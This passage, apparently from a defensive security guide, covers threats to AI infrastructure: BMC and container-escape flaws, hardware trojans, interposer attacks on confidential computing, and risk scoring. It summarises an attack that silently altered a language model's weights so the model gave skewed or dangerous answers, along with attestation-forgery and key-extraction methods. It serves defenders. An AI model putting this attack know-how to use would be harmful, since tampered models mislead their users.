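The strongest evidence concerns CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets a remote attacker bypass the login on AMI's MegaRAC SPx firmware. The flaw is in the Redfish Host Interface, a channel meant to let software on a server communicate with that server's own baseboard management controller (BMC). Eclypsium, a firmware and hardware security vendor, disclosed it in March 2025. CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, and it was reportedly the first BMC flaw listed there (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

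CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence that attackers have used it, so this kind of attack is no longer theoretical. But the catalogue doesn't give the number of victims, so an analyst can't use it to calculate a yearly rate of attacks. Exposure is easier to measure. TechRadar reports that runZero's scans found 86,000 BMCs that anyone on the internet could reach, and 120,000 more devices on internal networks. Many of these may have no exploitable flaw today, but a new flaw or a weak password could let an attacker take over those on the internet.

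A previous customer of a rented server may also have left code in its firmware. In 2019 Eclypsium described attacks it named Cloudborne, in which malicious code in a BMC survives when the operating system is reinstalled, the hypervisor is reset, or the cloud company passes the server to its next customer. The finding is seven years old, and cloud companies may well clean their servers more thoroughly now.

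### From a tenant's container to the host

A tenant whose container runs on a shared server has no direct control of the firmware, but could gain it through a flaw in the software that sets up the container. A container normally needs access to the driver to use a GPU. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this access as the container starts, and part of the toolkit runs with full privileges on the host. Eclypsium points out that this adds a way out of the container that CPU-only systems don't have.

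In July 2025 the security company Wiz published one such flaw, CVE-2025-23266. A privileged part of the toolkit accepted some settings from the container image, the package of files that the tenant supplies. A hostile image could use those settings to make the toolkit load and run the tenant's code with control of the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

For an operator that runs strangers' containers, this route is probably more likely than Rowhammer. The attacker doesn't need vulnerable memory chips or days of searching, and error correction doesn't stop the attack. It is also much easier to fix, because a software update removes the flaw, whereas no update completely removes Rowhammer. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine limits the damage further, because a tenant who escapes from the container still has to get through the hypervisor.

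An administrator on a server can often send commands to its baseboard management controller (BMC) over an internal connection, without the BMC's password. A tenant who escapes to the host might therefore plant code in the BMC that is still there when the next customer uses the machine. On a system map, this adds an arrow from "co-tenant" to "host administrator" and one from "host administrator" to every later user of the machine.

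### A chatbot with altered weights

In October 2026 Eclypsium showed that an attacker working below the operating system could remotely change a language model's weights. CNN first reported the work in Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The researchers made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The change took less than a minute and users would see no sign of it, according to 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

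The minute presumably covers only the change itself, because the attack assumed extensive access. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the attacker must control either the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), and that protective settings must be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processors, which takes over networking, encryption and some security work from the server's CPU. Like a GPU, it can use direct memory access, so an attacker who controls it can read and change code and data in the server's memory unless an IOMMU or similar protection restricts that access.

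An attacker can gain control of a DPU, though it is difficult. In a 2026 conference talk, Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, presented a way to bypass Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. He used it to plant code that runs before the card's operating system, then attacked the host's memory from the card.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block these routes, as 何 reports. This is consistent with Eclypsium's result, since the demonstration assumed that the protections were off. The companies disagree about how often they are off in practice, and neither seems to have published a figure. Many systems leave the main protection of this kind, the IOMMU, off by default.

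The reply is also more convincing for a DPU than for a BMC. On many servers, a start-up setting turns the IOMMU on or off, and NVIDIA's researchers changed start-up settings from a BMC. An attacker who controls the BMC might therefore be able to switch off the IOMMU's protection and restart the server. The restart would interrupt the service, giving the operator a chance to notice.

Both companies have a commercial interest in how people read this result. Eclypsium launched a product in June 2025 that monitors firmware and hardware in AI data centres, and joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups that December. NVIDIA sells the hardware and, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), was a partner in the demonstration. The result is better supported by two independent hardware security specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible, as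 Kalaycı reports. Eclypsium also briefed the NSA and CISA, but this does not mean that either agency endorsed the findings.

The demonstration is good evidence that someone with this access can change a model's answers on a chosen subject. The Toronto attacks on image models showed less, since they mostly made the models useless. The demonstration's two striking answers are much weaker evidence of how reliably an attacker could steer a model, or of whether routine test questions would reveal the change.

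Checking a model's file before loading it can't detect changes made afterwards. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a privileged component can alter a model "after the normal verification steps have completed". A checksum of the weights in memory could catch the change, but only if the program computing the checksum runs somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

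An attacker might choose a less conspicuous target than medical advice. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes an example from Eclypsium's report in which a small change makes a coding model more likely to weaken security checks or choose an unsafe component. The damage would then spread to every program the model helps write. Geller also reports that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An analyst checking firmware should therefore not neglect ordinary updates and passwords, which protect the host machine.

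### Counterfeit parts and malicious circuits

Hardware can also be counterfeit or sabotaged before it reaches the data centre. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, warns of counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels. Counterfeiters want to sell bad parts at the price of good ones and have no interest in the buyer's model, whereas a saboteur needs the part to work normally until the attack.

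Counterfeiting of network equipment is well documented. In May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco devices. According to the US Department of Justice, his suppliers in China and Hong Kong altered older or cheaper devices to look like new and more expensive ones. The buyers included hospitals, schools and the military, and the devices often failed. If counterfeit GPUs follow the same pattern, an operator should expect breakdowns, wrong results from worn chips and firmware that the maker won't update, all of which are more likely than spying.

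Deliberate tampering has also happened, but the documented cases involve finished products and their firmware. Internal NSA documents that journalists published in 2014 describe staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing spying tools and sending it on. The evidence for added chips is much weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden spying chips on Supermicro motherboards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

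As far as the public record shows, malicious circuits inside processors have appeared only in research. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a working processor made with a tiny extra circuit that stores charge. Each time a program switches a particular wire, the circuit gains a little charge, which then leaks away. If a program switches the wire often enough in a short time, the charge crosses a threshold and the processor gives that program full privileges. Ordinary programs almost never do this, so the chip passes its tests. The attacker needs access to the design or the factory, so this mainly concerns people who expect a government to target them.

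Finding a malicious circuit in a chip is possible but usually destroys the chip. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared microscope images of four chips with their design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. A company that buys GPUs doesn't have the design files for this comparison, and a clean result for one chip wouldn't prove that the others are clean.

A malicious circuit belongs at the bottom of the shop's list of risks, because anyone able to put one into a GPU has more valuable targets than refunds on kettles. A developer with very valuable weights has more reason to worry about one, but should probably worry first about someone altering firmware during delivery, because that takes far less effort than altering a chip.

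### Six checks, in order

The order matters because the later checks depend on the earlier ones. An operator can't patch a controller that isn't on its list.

**Inventory.** For each server, the operator lists every device with its own firmware: the BMC, the start-up firmware, GPUs, DPUs and other network cards, disks, and any switches between GPUs. Each entry should include the maker, the firmware version and who can update it. The operator should then scan the management network and compare the results with the list, since forgotten controllers often still respond. The recorded versions can be wrong because devices report their own, and an attacker who controls a BMC can make it report any version.

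**Signed firmware.** The maker attaches a digital signature to each release, and the device rejects firmware without a valid one. The operator should ask when the device checks, because a device that checks only when staff install an update will miss code that someone writes directly to the chip, as NVIDIA's team did with the host's settings. A device that also checks at every start is more likely to catch it. The operator should also confirm that Secure Boot is on and that a password protects the start-up settings.

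A valid signature shows who released the firmware, not whether it is safe. Genuine firmware can contain serious flaws, as the AMI package did. An old release with known flaws still has a valid signature, so the device also needs to block the installation of older versions. Lyakhov's work on the BlueField-3 shows that the code that checks firmware can have flaws too.

NVIDIA recommends putting baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on a separate network and never exposing them to the internet. A tester should check this by trying to reach a BMC from the internet, from an office computer and from inside a tenant's container, because a network diagram isn't enough evidence. All three attempts should fail. The tester should also check which physical network port each BMC uses, because some can fall back to the server's ordinary port when their dedicated port has no cable.

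Network isolation does not block the internal connection between a server and its BMC, so a tenant who has taken over the host may still reach the BMC. It also does not stop an intruder who has stolen the password of an administrator with access to the isolated network.

**Patch age** is the number of days since the maker released a fix that a device still lacks. The analyst should look at the oldest value as well as the average, because one neglected controller can give an intruder a way onto the management network. If 99 servers are up to date and one is 500 days behind, the average is only five days. Waiting for proof of attacks before patching is also a poor policy. CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities at least 12 weeks after the flaw was disclosed, and attackers must have been using it before it was listed.

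A machine with a patch age of zero can still be vulnerable or already compromised. Some flaws have no patch, including new ones that nobody has reported and old ones such as the password leak from 2013, which NVIDIA's team could still exploit. A patch also may not remove code that an attacker planted earlier. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malicious code that infected the management controllers of HP servers, blocked firmware updates and made them appear to have succeeded.

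**Verification between tenants.** When a customer gives up a whole server, the provider should rewrite its firmware from a trusted copy, delete any accounts the customer added to the baseboard management controller (BMC), and restore the settings. It should then read the firmware back and compare it with the trusted copy, preferably through hardware other than the BMC being tested. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, can replace part of this work.

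The share of server time this process takes up depends on how often tenants change. If it takes 15 minutes, it uses about 0.03 per cent of the server's time for a customer who stays a month, but 20 per cent for jobs that last an hour, which few providers would accept. Eclypsium lists checking firmware between jobs among the challenges of cleaning shared machines. A reasonable compromise is to run the full process whenever a tenant has had administrator rights on the host, and at regular intervals otherwise. Firmware changes made by a tenant who escaped from a container would then go undetected until the next scheduled run.

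Even if a server's firmware matches the expected version exactly, the check shows only its state at that moment. It also covers only chips whose firmware the provider can read, which excludes some disks and network cards. A customer who starts using a clean server is still exposed to flaws that emerge later.

**Supplier evidence.** The operator should buy from the maker or an authorised distributor, check serial numbers with the maker, and record who handled the equipment in transit. NVIDIA also advises asking vendors how they build, test and maintain their BMC firmware, and insisting on basic protections against memory attacks. It is also useful to request a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. Without one, a buyer may not know that a server sold under another manufacturer's name contains AMI firmware, and may ignore a warning that applies to it. Cybersecurity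 News reports that G7 guidance on these lists for AI systems now covers infrastructure as well as models and datasets.

This evidence about paperwork and habits makes a counterfeit much less likely, but it can't reveal a circuit that somebody added at the factory. A supplier also may not know what its own suppliers did.

A customer who rents servers can't carry out most of these checks and has to ask the provider about them. The most revealing question for the shop is what the provider does to a server's BMC between customers. The shop can add the answer to its map if the provider names the procedure and the date it was last run on that machine. If the provider says only that it wipes the disks, the shop should treat every previous customer as a possible administrator of its server.

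## Judging what encrypted memory and hardware identity checks protect

Confidential computing is meant to stop host administrators, and anyone who takes over a management controller, from reading or changing a customer's data. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys they never see, and its signed attestation lets the customer check the machine before trusting it with secrets. Unlike most of the defences described so far, it is meant to protect the customer from the company that owns the machine as well as from strangers.

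### From encrypted weights to a running model

Suppose the shop has trained its refund model on years of customers' letters and doesn't want the cloud company to read the letters or the weights. It encrypts the weights, uploads them, and keeps the key on its own computer. The model then starts in five steps.

1. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that exists only while the machine runs, so the hypervisor sees only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. Inside the processor the data is plain, because the circuits can't calculate with ciphertext.

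2. The GPU restarts in protected mode. It checks the signatures on its firmware and closes most of its memory to the rest of the server. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested this barrier on an H100 by reading its control registers from outside, about 4.2 million reads in all. In normal mode 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value, and in protected mode 0.02 per cent did. NVIDIA doesn't publish what the 1,042 registers that still answer are for.

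3. The GPU driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees a secret with the GPU and derives 44 separate keys from it. From then on, data crosses the PCIe link in encrypted form. The sender encrypts it and leaves it in a shared buffer that the host can see, and the receiver collects and decrypts it. Counters on each channel make the receiver reject an old message that somebody sends again.

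4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report. The GPU's report contains 64 records, many of them hashes of its firmware and settings, which a checking program compares with NVIDIA's published values.

5. The shop's computer checks the reports. If they are in order, it sends the key for the weights, and the virtual machine decrypts them and loads them into the GPU.

The processor's report works roughly like this:

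σ = Sign(s, m ‖ n ‖ p)

Here s is a private signing key that should never leave the processor, and σ is the signature made with it. The measurement m is a hash of the software loaded at launch, n is a random number the shop has just sent, and p is a public key the virtual machine has just made. The symbol ‖ means "joined to". If m matches the expected hash, the shop can tell which software started, and if the report contains n, the shop can tell that the report is new. The shop uses p to encrypt the key for the weights, so only the virtual machine that made p can decrypt that key. All of this depends on s staying secret.

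Host administrators can still switch the server off, because neither the CPU's protection nor the GPU's covers availability. Gu and colleagues found that commands to the GPU were encrypted but most of the information about the command queue was not, so a hostile host could follow the GPU's activity and perhaps repeat or omit commands. The time a transfer took was also a side channel that revealed something about its size. They couldn't determine how well NVIDIA protects the data path that carries weights and prompts, because that software is closed source.

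### What each generation of GPU encrypts

Whether GPU memory itself is encrypted is harder to find out than it should be. The answer for NVIDIA's chips, as far as public sources allow one, is this:

| Generation | GPU memory | PCIe link | NVLink between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100, RTX A6000) | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Hopper (H100) | Plain, but closed to the host | Encrypted, apart from some control data | Plain |
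| Blackwell (B200) | Sources conflict | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Rubin | Unconfirmed | NVIDIA says protected | NVIDIA says protected |

Hopper was the first GPU generation with a commercial confidential computing mode. The cards on which researchers have flipped bits all lack this mode, so it cannot protect an operator who runs A6000s.

An H100 stores model weights unencrypted in its memory and relies on access controls to protect them. The physical risk is limited because the memory is in the same package as the processor, and an attacker who opens the package will probably destroy the chip. The links between H100s are easier to reach. Later software lets one virtual machine use several H100s, but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted for speed. A model too large for one H100 therefore sends its intermediate results, which derive from customers' messages, over wires that someone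 inside the server could tap.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell chips add encryption of both memory and NVLink, but no cloud company then offered the chips in protected mode, so nobody could test this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used B200s but did not examine security. Its introduction describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, yet its list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. For Rubin, NVIDIA advertises protection across the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections of a whole rack, which also leaves unclear whether GPU memory is encrypted. An analyst should write "closed to the host" for both and ask NVIDIA whether the memory itself is encrypted.

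The protection reduces performance relatively little when it is set up well. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent when B200s answered requests, and 10 to 13 per cent when eight of them trained a model. With common software at its default settings, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent, mostly because small commands each took about 12 microseconds longer. A provider who has only seen the larger figure has a reason to leave protected mode off, so the shop shouldn't assume that it is on.

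### A circuit board between the processor and its memory

The weak point turned out to be the server's ordinary memory. It comes in modules that anyone can pull out of a slot, and an attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the module and the slot. Researchers published three such attacks in 2025 and another in September 2026:

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Access | What it obtained |
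|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | The motherboard | Reading and writing of protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The server | Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The server and its operating-system kernel | Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit, and control of the host's software | Protected memory; a forged launch measurement |

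SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX relies on SGX to sign its reports.

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive eavesdropping attacks. The WireTap device can be built from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. In *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

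Listening to encrypted memory is useful because of how the processor encrypts it:

c = E(k, a, d)

The ciphertext c depends only on the key k, the address a and the data d, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the listener sees the same ciphertext twice. Suppose the shop's software stores "refund" or "no refund" at one address. The listener sees only two ciphertexts there, and once they learn what one means, they can read every later decision.

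The same idea works against a signing key, though it takes more work. To make a signature, the program processes a secret number a few bits at a time and looks up each group of bits in a table, which has 16 entries if the groups are four bits long. An eavesdropper who can recognise which of the 16 ciphertexts was read learns four bits, so recovering a 256-bit number takes 64 such observations. That number and the finished signature are enough to calculate the signing key. TEE.fail needed to observe only one signing operation by Intel's software.

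Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted this attack by varying the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, server chip makers dropped that protection to encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The encryption engine is a fixed circuit, and Intel has indicated that no update can change it.

Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with memory rather than only observing it. The Battering RAM board makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address they are allowed to use. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack works on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace.

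DDR5's new memory command format blocks this trick, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) discards writes instead. When the board drops a write, the old ciphertext stays in place and decrypts normally. The attack works because main memory lacks "freshness", the paper's term for protection against out-of-date data, so the processor has no way to check that what it reads is current. The GPU link has counters that guard against old messages, but main memory has none.

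On TDX, the team used this to corrupt the page tables that Intel's trusted firmware keeps for each virtual machine, which gave them access to any part of memory. They then tried to switch a victim's machine into debug mode, which lets the host copy its memory as plain data. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of working, so at least one of five would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation report looked the same as before.

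This worked only in TDX's default mode. An optional setting called cryptographic integrity stops one virtual machine from tampering with another's memory, and Intel (2025) had already recommended it as a defence against Battering RAM. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) rightly separates this result from the forged measurement, which works in both modes. To forge a measurement, the attacker starts his own virtual machine, with whatever spying software he likes, and overwrites its measurement with a trusted machine's. The processor then signs the false value with its genuine key.

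### What a false machine needs

A stolen signing key does more damage than stolen data. When the shop checks σ, it learns only that someone with s signed m, n and p. Normally the signer is a genuine processor, which reports accurate values. A thief with a copy of s can write the expected m into a report, sign it, and run the shop's model on a machine with no protection. The certificate is genuine, so the check succeeds. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel listed as fully up to date.

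The GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU in protected mode exists somewhere. The shop relies on the software in the virtual machine to identify that GPU as the one it's using, and on the processor's report as evidence that the software can be trusted. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running an unprotected language-model service.

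An attacker needs physical access to a customer's server to read that customer's memory with an interposer, but to forge reports he needs only one server of the right type, which he can buy and take apart at home. Guards at the shop's data centre don't protect against forged reports unless the shop also checks that each report came from a machine in that building.

The attacker still has to get the shop to connect to his machine. The operator can arrange that easily, and outsiders may be able to too. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a connection meant for a genuine server went to a compromised one without the client noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to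 process WhatsApp messages privately.

### Attacks that need no visit

In 2026 researchers also broke AMD's protection with software alone. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which exploits the way an AMD processor routes memory traffic during start-up. A malicious host can use it to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge its reports. The attack succeeded every time and needed no code inside the victim's machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) achieves the same result with a different method. During start-up, a security processor fills in a table that records who owns each piece of memory. Mior diverts those writes to a device the attacker controls, so the security processor treats the protection as set up when it isn't.

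*SKYFALL* gets around memory encryption by reading traces of a protected machine's data inside the processor, where the data is unencrypted. The attacker again needs control of the host's software.

Flaws of this kind put a customer who distrusts the operator at risk, but makers can often fix them with new firmware. The processor's signed report states the firmware version, so the customer can refuse a machine that lacks the fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software can extract the secret seed from which AMD's Milan generation of processors derives its signing keys. AMD uses a different key for each firmware version, so an attacker who has the seed can sign a report stating a version he isn't running. The customer therefore can't rely on the version a Milan machine reports, and the seed can't be replaced because it is burned into the chip. A customer with very sensitive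 data should probably refuse Milan machines.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and that it disclosed these limits in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on that later attack.

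The reply is accurate and a fair answer to some customers. If the shop is worried only about other tenants, or a criminal who has broken into the hypervisor remotely, it doesn't need to worry about an interposer. *PAL*M* (2026), a research system for attesting properties of a model, sets the same limit, excluding attacks that tap memory connections or swap GPUs.

This is a poor answer for a customer whose adversary is the operator, because he bought the product to avoid trusting the operator and would still have to trust the operator with the building. Descriptions of the technology make this worse. Asad and Grunseid, for example, say that confidential computing shuts out "someone with physical access" and that the hardware detects replayed memory. Intel's own statement contradicts both claims. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model includes attackers with physical access to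 the host and excludes only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip package. A customer who combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU gets only Intel's narrower promise, because the virtual machine holds the keys to both.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also addresses the objection about physical access, and quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues list who might have that long with a server: technicians, contractors, anyone who handles it in transit, and governments that can compel access. The equipment costs $159, so price no longer rules out any of them.

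Even so, the protection helps somewhat against insiders. One administrator could otherwise copy the memory of a thousand servers from a desk, but with the protection in place and the software flaws patched, somebody has to open each server. TEE.fail and DDRop also need control of the host's software, so a technician who has physical access but no administrator's account can't carry them out alone. If a provider never gives one person both kinds of access, an attacker has to recruit two people. None of this helps if the company itself decides to read the memory, since it can supply both kinds of access.

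Most of the proposed remedies depend again on trusting the operator. Some services now keep a list of processors known to be in guarded buildings and refuse all others. Intel suggests that owners identify their platforms by their certificates. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. Any of these would stop a fake machine in someone's garage, but not an attack by staff at an approved building.

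If a large cloud company uses confidential computing, a customer can reasonably rate theft by a single remote administrator as much less likely. But the customer should rate theft by the company itself, or by a government with power over it, as about as likely as before.

### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report identifies software but, like a firmware signature, doesn't show that the software is safe. If somebody planted a backdoor in the shop's model before the shop encrypted it, the weights will arrive intact and the backdoor will still work. The report may not cover the weights, because m describes what the machine loaded at launch and the weights usually load later. To include them, the software has to hash them and add the result to the evidence. A system like *PAL*M* can also attest to a model's properties, but signing a test result doesn't make the test more reliable.

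Measured software can also have flaws. Lin and colleagues attacked genuine NVIDIA drivers, and an attestation report naming one of those versions would have been accurate. A flaw in the inference engine can let a remote user into the protected machine. Memory encryption doesn't hinder that user, because the processor decrypts everything for the programs inside.

The report also describes only the start of the virtual machine, so a bit that flips an hour later doesn't change it. Encryption can make an accidental flip worse. With the usual method, one flipped bit of ciphertext turns a whole 16-byte block into nonsense when the processor decrypts it, which would corrupt eight 16-bit weights instead of one. An integrity check detects this corruption. The shop still needs its checksums and test inputs, and can run them inside the protected machine.

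The most practical gap is that protecting the model server doesn't protect the rest of the pipeline. On the shop's map, a customer's message first reaches a gateway server, which decrypts it. If the gateway is an ordinary virtual machine, the cloud company can read the message there. The same applies to logs and to the software that pays the refund.

### Questions for a provider

A provider that really runs such a service should be able to answer these in writing.

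1. Which processor and GPU models will run our work, and is protected mode on for all of them? The answer should cover overflow servers at busy times.

2. Where do you decrypt our customers' messages? "Inside the attested virtual machine" is the answer to hope for. "At the load balancer" means that the protection starts too late.

3. Is the GPU's memory encrypted or only closed to the host, and is NVLink encrypted? On H100s, an honest provider will say no to encryption of either.

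4. Who checks the attestation reports, and who holds the key to the weights? If the provider does both, the customer is taking its word for everything.

5. What does the measurement cover? Ask whether it includes the inference engine and a hash of the weights, and whether an outsider can rebuild the software and get the same value.

6. What ties the processor's report, the GPU's report and our connection to the same machine? A vague answer here is a bad sign after the results from Dresden.

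7. How would you reject a valid report from a machine you don't own? The provider should have a list of its processors and check each report against it.

8. Which firmware versions do you refuse, and how soon after a fix? For TDX, ask whether cryptographic integrity is on. For SEV-SNP, ask about Fabricked, Mior and SKYFALL by name, and whether any Milan processors remain.

9. Can any one person both open a server and administer its host software? Ask too who inspects memory slots after repairs and deliveries, and when they last did.

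10. What leaves the protected machine in plain form? Logs, crash reports and debugging tools are the usual leaks, and the provider can close most of them without new hardware.

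## Calculating the whole system's risk and choosing defences

By this stage an analyst has a list of weaknesses in memory, firmware, shared hardware and the provider's procedures, and more possible defences than most operators can pay for. To choose among the defences, the analyst links the weaknesses into routes that end in harm, estimates how often each route would succeed, and works out which defences block it.

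### Attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with OR. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to listen to the owner and the owner has to say it aloud, so the tree joins those two steps with AND.

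The analyst gives a value to each step at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of the steps below it, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe an employee for $20,000. Paying the employee better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest such attack would then cost only $60,000, because the attacker could threaten him instead.

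Suppose a hospital uses a language model to help nurses decide which emergency patients to see first. Part of its tree might look like this:

- Goal: a seriously ill patient waits too long because somebody tampered with the model
  - OR: another tenant flips bits in the weights
    - AND: the tenant's program runs on the same GPU
    - AND: the tenant finds a flip that changes the model's advice
    - AND: nobody detects the change in time
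  - OR: an intruder changes the weights through the management controller
  - OR: the hospital loads a weights file that somebody has altered
  - OR: text in a patient's record misleads the model

Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this for months if necessary. A nurse and a hardware engineer would probably add different branches.

With probabilities instead of costs, the rules are

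P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The second rule holds only if A and B are independent. The words "given A" in the first rule are easy to overlook. An attacker skilled enough to flip a useful bit may also be better than average at avoiding detection, so the estimate for the last step should be for such attackers rather than attackers in general.

### Scores and impact scales

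Many organisations use scores because they have no probabilities. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds attack trees for a healthcare assistant and scores each step with CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. A step's exploitability depends on how close the attacker must be, how complicated the step is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to help. The paper records impact only at the top of the tree, because the same stolen login can lead to several goals and counting harm at each step would count it more than once.

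This method gives a chain of steps the score of its hardest step. That makes sense for finding the most important obstacle, but it ignores the chain's length. If each step has a 30 per cent chance of success, a one-step route succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a three-step route only 2.7 per cent, yet both could get the same score.

The exploitability score also excludes alerts and logs, because they don't make an attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that these measures reduce risk and treat them separately. Under their method, a checksum would lower the score if it stopped an altered weights file from loading, but not if it only raised an alarm an hour later. An analyst who ranks defences by this score alone would undervalue most ways of detecting a bit flip.

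*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) rates the same kind of assistant on two simpler scales. Likelihood runs from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). Impact runs from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system), with 3 for recoverable harm to one patient. Multiplying the two ratings gives a risk score of 4 × 5 = 20 for misdiagnosing a critical illness and 3 × 3 = 9 for mixing up two patients' information.

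These scales help people agree on what counts as serious, since a doctor can dispute "recoverable harm to one patient" more easily than 0.56. But the numbers only rank the risks, so a 20 isn't necessarily about twice as bad as a 9. The likelihood scale also doesn't specify a time period. A memory attack would probably score 1 or 2 for likelihood, and might still score 1 after a defence made it a hundred times rarer. None of the study's attack paths involves a memory fault, so a hospital that copied its list would miss this kind of attack.

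### How FRAME scores risk

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automate much of this work for attacks on machine learning models. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one system and one kind of attacker. Eighteen answers describe how feasible attacks are, such as how easily the attacker could alter the training data, and 11 describe how bad each kind of harm would be. FRAME multiplies the feasibility answers relevant to an attack, puts the product on a logarithmic scale and stretches it to run from 0 to 1. It then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments. For an attack that works only digitally, the score is

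10 × feasibility × published success rate × impact

With values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 3.8 out of 10. For attacks that also work physically, such as a sticker on a road sign, FRAME combines the two likelihoods with the OR rule.

The printed impact formula appears to contain an error, which matters to anyone rebuilding the method. It subtracts each harm's severity from 1 and multiplies the results, so the impact falls as the harms get worse, although according to the text it should rise. For example, two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Subtracting that product from 1 gives 0.9, which fits the text and is presumably what the team meant.

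A FRAME score also has no unit of time. The stretching step scales each attack's feasibility relative to the others, so the easiest attack may get the highest possible feasibility score even if it is hard to carry out. A hospital can therefore use the scores to rank attacks, but not to estimate how many incidents to expect.

The team tested FRAME on six applications in use at different organisations. The applications scored customers' reviews, detected malware in email, steered mobile network traffic, ranked image quality, directed satellite beams and judged the relevance of products. Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed with the attacks FRAME ranked highest. Three experts on attacks against machine learning discussed each result and together rated the ranking's accuracy, giving an average of 9 out of 10.

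This is reasonable evidence that the rankings look sensible to people who know the systems, but weaker evidence that they are right. The experts all saw FRAME's rankings before giving an opinion, and nobody compared the rankings with attacks that had happened. A better test would have asked the experts to rank the attacks before seeing the output. The success rates are also uncertain, because a language model extracted them from research papers, and when the team checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Published rates can also be far higher than rates in the field, as the tests of traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars showed.

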